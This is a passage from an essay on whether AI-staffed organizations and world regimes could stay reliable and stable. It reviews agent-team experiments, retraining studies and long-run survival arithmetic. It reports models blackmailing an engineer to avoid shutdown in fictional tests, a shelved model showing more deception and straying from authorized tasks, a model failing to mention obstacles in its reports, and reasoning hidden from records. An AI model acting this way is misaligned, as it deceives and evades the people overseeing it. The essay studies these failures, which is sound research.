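Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but doesn't claim that the design works better than others. Zhu also admits that reviewers running on the same model as the workers may share their blind spots, which would matter in an administration made up of copies of one model. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, also want designers to borrow from organization theory, but they don't test the principles they propose.

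Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, tested their design by giving teams of eight agents long software projects. When the same problem kept coming up, an agent could propose a rule, which became part of the software that ran the team if enough other agents approved it. In one team, changes to how parts of the program exchanged data kept causing failures. At step 12 of 336, an agent proposed that a reviewer check every such change against the written specification and up-to-date test results. The team adopted the rule at step 21, first enforced it at step 26, and amended it at steps 33 and 59.

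The main experiment had 360 runs, covering ten projects, three AI models and four ways of organizing the work. Du and colleagues sorted their tests into groups and counted a group as complete only if the finished program passed every test in it. Teams that could make binding rules completed 19.8% of the groups. Otherwise identical teams that could not make rules completed 14.1%, and single agents completed 8.2%. The teams with rules also processed about 70% more text, which added to their cost, but they kept their advantage when Du and colleagues compared the teams at equal spending for two of the models.

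Agents with no memory of earlier work then received new projects. They passed 25.4% of the tests without any rules from an earlier team, 34.6% with the earlier team's rules as written text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced those rules.

This is decent evidence that an organization of agents can keep its routines when all its members change, and that it can revise them quickly. But most of the rules covered reviewing, testing and releasing code, which are peripheral. Nobody changed a team's goals halfway through, and the procedure for making rules stayed fixed.

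The teams also accumulated rules. Du and colleagues counted rules in 60 runs, in which teams adopted 405 and dropped only 12. The runs may have been too short for many rules to become outdated. Still, an organization that adds rules much faster than it removes them is likely to become more intricate, which makes it more work to reorganize.

### Reliable teams from unreliable members?

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, hopes to get reliable results from unreliable agents by dividing the work among them. In his writing system, one agent drafts a text. A second checks the draft against the sources for unsupported claims. A third judges the argument without access to the sources, so unlike a human reviewer, it can't break the rule against consulting them. Over 474 tasks, the second agent rejected 52% of the documents it examined, and the third scored final drafts about 25 points out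 of 100 higher than first drafts.

Tossing a coin would also produce the nearly even split between rejections and acceptances that Waites takes as a sign that the checker can tell good drafts from bad ones. The higher scores also result partly from the system's design, because it revises a draft until the critic gives it at least 85. Waites had no comparison group, used one family of models and relied on people to supervise the work throughout. He presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments.

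*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments with discouraging results for reviewers. The experiments compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. Within each comparison, every agent ran on the same version of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and meeting the cost target.

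With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. On the second task, recommending news articles that would attract many readers while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict its result on the other.

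Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it once they noticed. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from about 24 points to about 4. But in the news task, the explanation consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

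Neither group chats nor extra reviewers reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole program. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. With both measures in place, the teams behaved much like single agents in most of the tests.

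A regime that copied one well-tested AI official thousands of times could therefore get an administration that behaves quite differently from that official. If it later reorganized the administration, it would have to test the new arrangement even if it hadn't changed any of the AI systems. This is a new reason to think that reorganizing makes an organization less reliable, at least for a while. However, the experiment compared different arrangements without ever reorganizing a working team, and it covered only Claude models.

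### Changing a large software system

Software migrations, which move an old system to a new arrangement, offer a way to measure how quickly AI can reorganize something complex. In a large system, changing one definition can force changes in thousands of places, much like a cascade in an organization.

Google's advertising system stored many of its identification numbers in a format that stops at about 2.1 billion, and the company had to move them to a larger format. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) reports that three developers carried out 39 such migrations in twelve months. These took 93,574 edits, and AI wrote about 69% of them. The developers estimated that AI halved the time they needed.

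The models Google used probably saved less time than their share of the edits suggests, because people still had to check the results. Suppose a migration takes 100 days, 60 for writing the changes and 40 for checking them. If AI writes the changes ten times as fast, the migration still takes 46 days. Today's models are much stronger and can do more of the checking as well. How long a migration takes then depends on how far the people in charge trust the AI's checks.

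Combining the changes can also take longer than writing them. In one of Du and colleagues' software projects, an ordinary team of agents accepted 168 changes but merged only two bundles of changes into the shared program. The team with binding rules accepted 118 changes and merged 76 bundles. This is only one case, and the teams differed in other ways too, but it fits the cascade model's emphasis on the links between units.

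In both examples, programmers can run tests that soon show whether the new version still does what the old one did. A government would have no such test to show whether a reorganized tax office still treats people fairly, and some of the office's mistakes might take years to come to light.

### Retraining a model without losing its good conduct

A software migration usually doesn't change the system's purpose. Retraining an AI system is riskier because it may unintentionally change the system's values. Developers try to prevent this with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as they intend.

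In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models, including its own Claude 4, sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of retraining one of the Claude 4 models. The table shows how often it then misbehaved, averaged over three such tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

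| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of advice worked as well as a set 28 times as large, although they resembled the tests much less. They also improved the model's conduct in a broader audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits. A regime that retrained its AI officials to pass a test might therefore leave the underlying fault in place and no longer be able to detect it with that test.

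Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's intended character. The improvement lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. But that stage consisted of exercises in avoiding harm, so the result doesn't show that good conduct would survive long training in something else, such as collecting taxes or winning battles.

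OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Before the final stages of training, the company trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The effects of the bad documents tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. In realistic conversations and tasks, the good documents led to about the same scores as the bad ones. It looks like later training wiped out the effect of earlier training. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a regime could not assume that good conduct will last just because it lasted in one experiment.

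*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so the successes in the table are probably better than developers usually achieve.

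Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An AI official might therefore keep a full record of its actions but not its reasons. That would make the official less accountable, unless researchers can learn the reasons by examining the model's internal activity, which Lindsey's team is trying to do.

Developers can fix a fault quickly if they already know how to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to retrain a model that had one of ten known faults, such as deception or flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the faults with little loss of ability, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.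 Anthropic notes in its summary that the team did not test whether the improvements survive extensive training on other tasks. A regime could probably repair value drift quickly if it had a good test for it, but these results give less reason for hope about drift that nobody has thought to measure.

Repeated retraining can also make a system worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, on long series of small tasks. In one series, a network classified images with 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, though the later tasks were no harder. So an AI system may grow rigid as it ages even though it has no career to protect. But resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals largely prevented the decline. The networks were also tiny compared with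 today's models, and a developer can always train a new model from scratch.

### Replacing a model

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

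The tests slowed change. They stopped one release, and OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing others. But customers waited only weeks for a replacement, and could use the older GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A ministry that rejected a generation of recruits could hardly find and train another so fast.

The new model was not clearly more reliable than the one it replaced. OpenAI reported that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The tests seem to have kept reliability from falling as the company's models became more capable, which is what a regime would want, but they can do this only for the faults they detect.

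In October OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The new version is organized around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Stated goals are on Hannan and Freeman's list of core features, but the rewrite is weak evidence that a company can change its core easily. Editing a document doesn't by itself change a model's behaviour. The model needs new training or new instructions, and the retraining experiments suggest that its conduct may not follow the text closely. OpenAI also kept its own firm limits and human oversight, so the form of authority stayed much as it was.

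## Does rigidity still matter to a regime that has no rivals?

OpenAI's customers can switch to Anthropic or Google if the company goes too long without a good new model. A regime that governed the whole world and stopped anyone from setting up a rival would face no such pressure.

In structural inertia theory, rigid organizations die largely because others that suit the new conditions better take their clients and money. The model of two competing forms that Hannan and Freeman borrowed in 1977 makes it clear how much depends on this. If the second form has no members, X₂ is 0 and the equation for the first becomes

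dX₁/dt = r₁X₁ (K₁ − X₁) / K₁

so X₁ settles at K₁, the number the environment can support. A poor fit lowers K₁, but the form survives unless K₁ falls to zero. Now suppose there is a competitor that started out equally well suited and needs nearly the same things, with both competition coefficients at 0.9. In that case, a fall in K₁ of just over 10% is enough to eliminate the first form.

Japan was in a similar position while it was largely isolated. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns, which did the country little harm until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government rearmed.

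Selection acts on populations, so the theorem by Hannan and colleagues about rising median inertia doesn't help predict how a single regime will change. Without rivals, a regime escapes the main penalty for rigidity but also loses the pressure that makes organizations reliable, so it could become both rigid and unreliable and still survive.

A regime without rivals would also have nobody to learn from. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, points out that a world government could hardly benefit from other states' achievements. It credits the West's example with helping to end communism in Eastern Europe. For a totalitarian ruler, lacking such examples would be an advantage. Caplan concludes in a 2005 Econlib post that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a regime with no free neighbours could shut out demoralizing ideas without falling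 behind anyone.

### How a dominant institution might last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a regime of this kind a dominant institution. It has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Because loyal AI would do all the essential work, opponents couldn't bring the institution down by going on strike and would have to attack it. The institution would therefore need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing army. It might also need to stop them from leaving for parts of space it didn't control, where they could build a rival.

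The three authors worry less about natural disasters. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of a natural disaster causing human extinction or permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do worldwide damage mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, killing plants. AI systems running on nuclear power or stored fuel wouldn't need plants, and no biological disease could infect them. A local disaster would destroy only some of the regime's copies.

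*AGI and Lock-in* expresses particular confidence that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because this would be "compatible with complete stagnation". A regime that gave up economic growth and new technology would seldom face unfamiliar situations. Its AI systems would therefore have little to learn, and learning is the main way their goals might drift.

Structural inertia theory defines inertia relative to the speed of the environment, so a regime that stopped its environment from changing wouldn't be inert, however rarely it reorganized. Refusing to change would then be a way to survive. This is consistent with the theory, even though it seems to reverse it. Firms can't stop their environment from changing because they don't control what their customers want or what their competitors invent, but a world government might control much of both.

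In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a less bleak way that change could end. He thinks AI could speed up invention so much that society approaches technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it can. There would then be no new inventions to upset the existing order. Like a stagnant society, a mature one would have stopped inventing, but it would be far better equipped to deflect an asteroid.

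MacAskill also thinks rivals might exist without being dangerous. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several regimes could last, each too secure for the others to replace. Selection among them would be weak even though nobody governed the whole world. They could still copy one another, or lose faith in their own systems after seeing how others lived, so they wouldn't be as isolated as a single world government.

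### Would a world government rot?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the absence of rivals would make a government safe. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he observes that some kinds of systems decay while others renew themselves. As programmers haphazardly adapt large software systems to new features, hardware and customers, they tie together parts that used to be separate. Each further change becomes harder to make, until the owners discard the system and write a new one. Legal codes also become more complex and harder to change. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall.

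By contrast, industries with many different firms keep innovating, and life on Earth as a whole keeps accumulating new forms, even though individual firms and organisms die. Hanson leaves open which group a world government belongs to. He asks whether keeping it very simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

He describes rising intricacy in software, so the cascade model supports the idea that such systems get harder to reorganize, but it's less clear that this causes them to fail.

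Firms are Hanson's weakest example. He cites Daepp and colleagues, who found that companies' death rates don't depend on age, and bases his claim that firms rot on their slower growth. But a firm may grow slowly because it has already filled its market, and a world government has no more territory to win. Also, many of the company deaths in that study were mergers or acquisitions, and a world government has no rival that could take it over.

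The software example is better, but it depends on change from outside. A program that nobody modifies can run for as long as its hardware and its users' needs stay the same. A stagnant regime would need few modifications, so this kind of decay mainly threatens a regime that keeps developing. But such a regime might have AI systems that could rewrite the tangled parts far more easily than people can.

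Hanson's legal example suggests that a single ruler can sometimes reverse the decay. The Roman emperor Justinian had his officials restructure and simplify the legal code in the sixth century, and Napoleon adapted the result more than 1,200 years later. By then Justinian's empire was long gone, and the code had lasted because other states found it useful.

Empires are the closest comparison to a regime with no rivals. Hanson later added a note about the study of ageing premodern states, but those states usually had neighbours. The simulation of Old World states is more relevant because its largest empires collapsed from within. Competition for elite positions caused these collapses, and it might not arise if AI systems held those positions and didn't care about status.

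Together, Hanson's examples are decent evidence that large systems become clumsy and stop innovating if nothing replaces them, but weaker evidence that they die. A clumsy regime with no rivals could govern badly for a very long time.

His contrast between decay and renewal also involves the survival of two different things, civilization and a particular set of goals. Suppose there are ten independent states, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century. If the collapses are unrelated, the chance that all ten collapse in the same century is one in ten billion. People in the surviving states can resettle or rebuild the others. A world government with a 1% chance of collapse is a far greater risk to civilization. But a founder who wants one particular set of goals to last would prefer the world government, because the ten states offer no assurance about whose goals survive.

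A world government could try to get some of the benefits of having rivals by letting its provinces or agencies compete and closing those that did badly. This would restore selection for reliability inside the regime. But competition is useful only if the competitors differ, and a regime afraid of value drift would want to limit their differences.

### Shifts that remain without rivals

Some natural shocks would still affect the whole regime at once. A supervolcano could destroy ports, factories and power lines faster than the regime could replace them, even if the AI systems survived. Preparation would matter more than the ability to reorganize, except in a disaster that nobody had planned for.

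New technology can threaten even a regime that has no rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that a regime might rely on a less capable kind of AI because its goals were more stable. Anyone who built a more capable kind could then threaten the regime, so it would have to detect and prevent such work. Halting all technological development would remove this danger but leave the regime with whatever defences it had at the time. If it halted development before it could leave Earth, it would eventually die with the planet, although complex life probably has another one to two billion years.

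Internal division could bring rivals back. Hanson warns that as the threat from outside weakens, people in government are freer to fight one another and seek favours. AI systems might avoid this if they all shared the same goals, but Finnveden and colleagues think systems in different places could interpret those goals differently and end up in conflict. They suggest that a central source settle unclear cases for everyone. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure, so they propose requiring several interpreters to agree before anyone acts. If the regime did split, its parts would become rivals, and the slower one would be in danger.

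The regime could also make mistakes, and those of a world government would affect everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, since a single hack might cause worldwide trouble if power were centralized enough. MacAskill expects leaders to make fewer mistakes with advanced AI, because it would forecast the results of their plans much better. This is plausible for mistakes about facts, but better forecasting doesn't help if the regime accurately pursues a goal that leads to disaster.

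Hanson later came to worry about that case. He invented futarchy, a form of government in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals while cultural change gradually shrank the population towards extinction. If AI did all of the regime's work, it might even keep running after its subjects had died out.

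Another of Hanson's later posts on Overcoming Bias, *Dangers of Competent Governance*, argues that governments' past incompetence left room for competition, which kept cultures suited to their conditions. Better government would reduce that competition, so places would decline faster if they pursued harmful goals and improve faster if they pursued good ones. Hanson thinks this greater variety would be useful in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But that benefit depends on there being more than one government. If a single government ran the world and had harmful goals, there would be no better-governed society to take over.

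### The arithmetic of lasting a million years

Suppose a regime meets one serious shift of any kind every century, and each shift has the same chance q of ending it. The chance that it survives n shifts is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, about half of such regimes would be gone after 69 shifts, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. The median life is therefore about 6,900 years. That is longer than any state has lasted, but less than 1% of a million years, which would bring 10,000 shifts.

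| Chance that a shift is fatal | Median life | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 6,900 years | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 69,000 years | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 690,000 years | 37% |
| 1 in 14,400 | about 1 million years | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 6.9 million years | 90% |

If an AI regime faces one shift per century, it has even odds of lasting a million years only if the chance that each shift ends it is about 1 in 14,400. If natural shocks, technology, division and errors were equally dangerous, each could have only about a 1 in 58,000 chance of ending the regime in a given century. Ord puts the risk to humanity from natural disasters alone at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An AI regime would therefore have to be considerably hardier than humanity is now, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that it would be.

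No track record could show that a regime was this safe. A regime with a 1% risk of failing each century has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years, so surviving that long would be only weak evidence that its true risk was far lower.

Stagnation should make shifts rarer, but each one may be more dangerous because the regime has forgotten how to reorganize. If shifts fell from one a century to one every thousand years and the chance that each is fatal rose from 1% to 5%, the regime's median life would roughly double, to about 13,500 years. If that chance rose to 20% instead, the median life would fall to about 3,100 years. Rigidity therefore still matters without rivals, but a regime can offset much of its effect by making shifts rare.

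The table is based on a risk that is known and never changes, and both assumptions may make long survival look harder than it is. Suppose the true risk per century is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The regime then has a nearly 50% chance of lasting a million years, because it would almost certainly survive that long at the lower risk. If the risk were known to be the average of the two, about 0.5%, it would have almost no chance.

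The risk could also fall as the regime gains experience, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. A government secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to about 1.3 million years. If the regime had a 96% chance of surviving each period, it would have about even odds of surviving all seventeen. That 96% is a much stricter requirement than it sounds next to the figures in the table, because the last period alone lasts about 655,000 years, and a 96% chance of surviving it means a risk of only about 1 in 160,000 per century.
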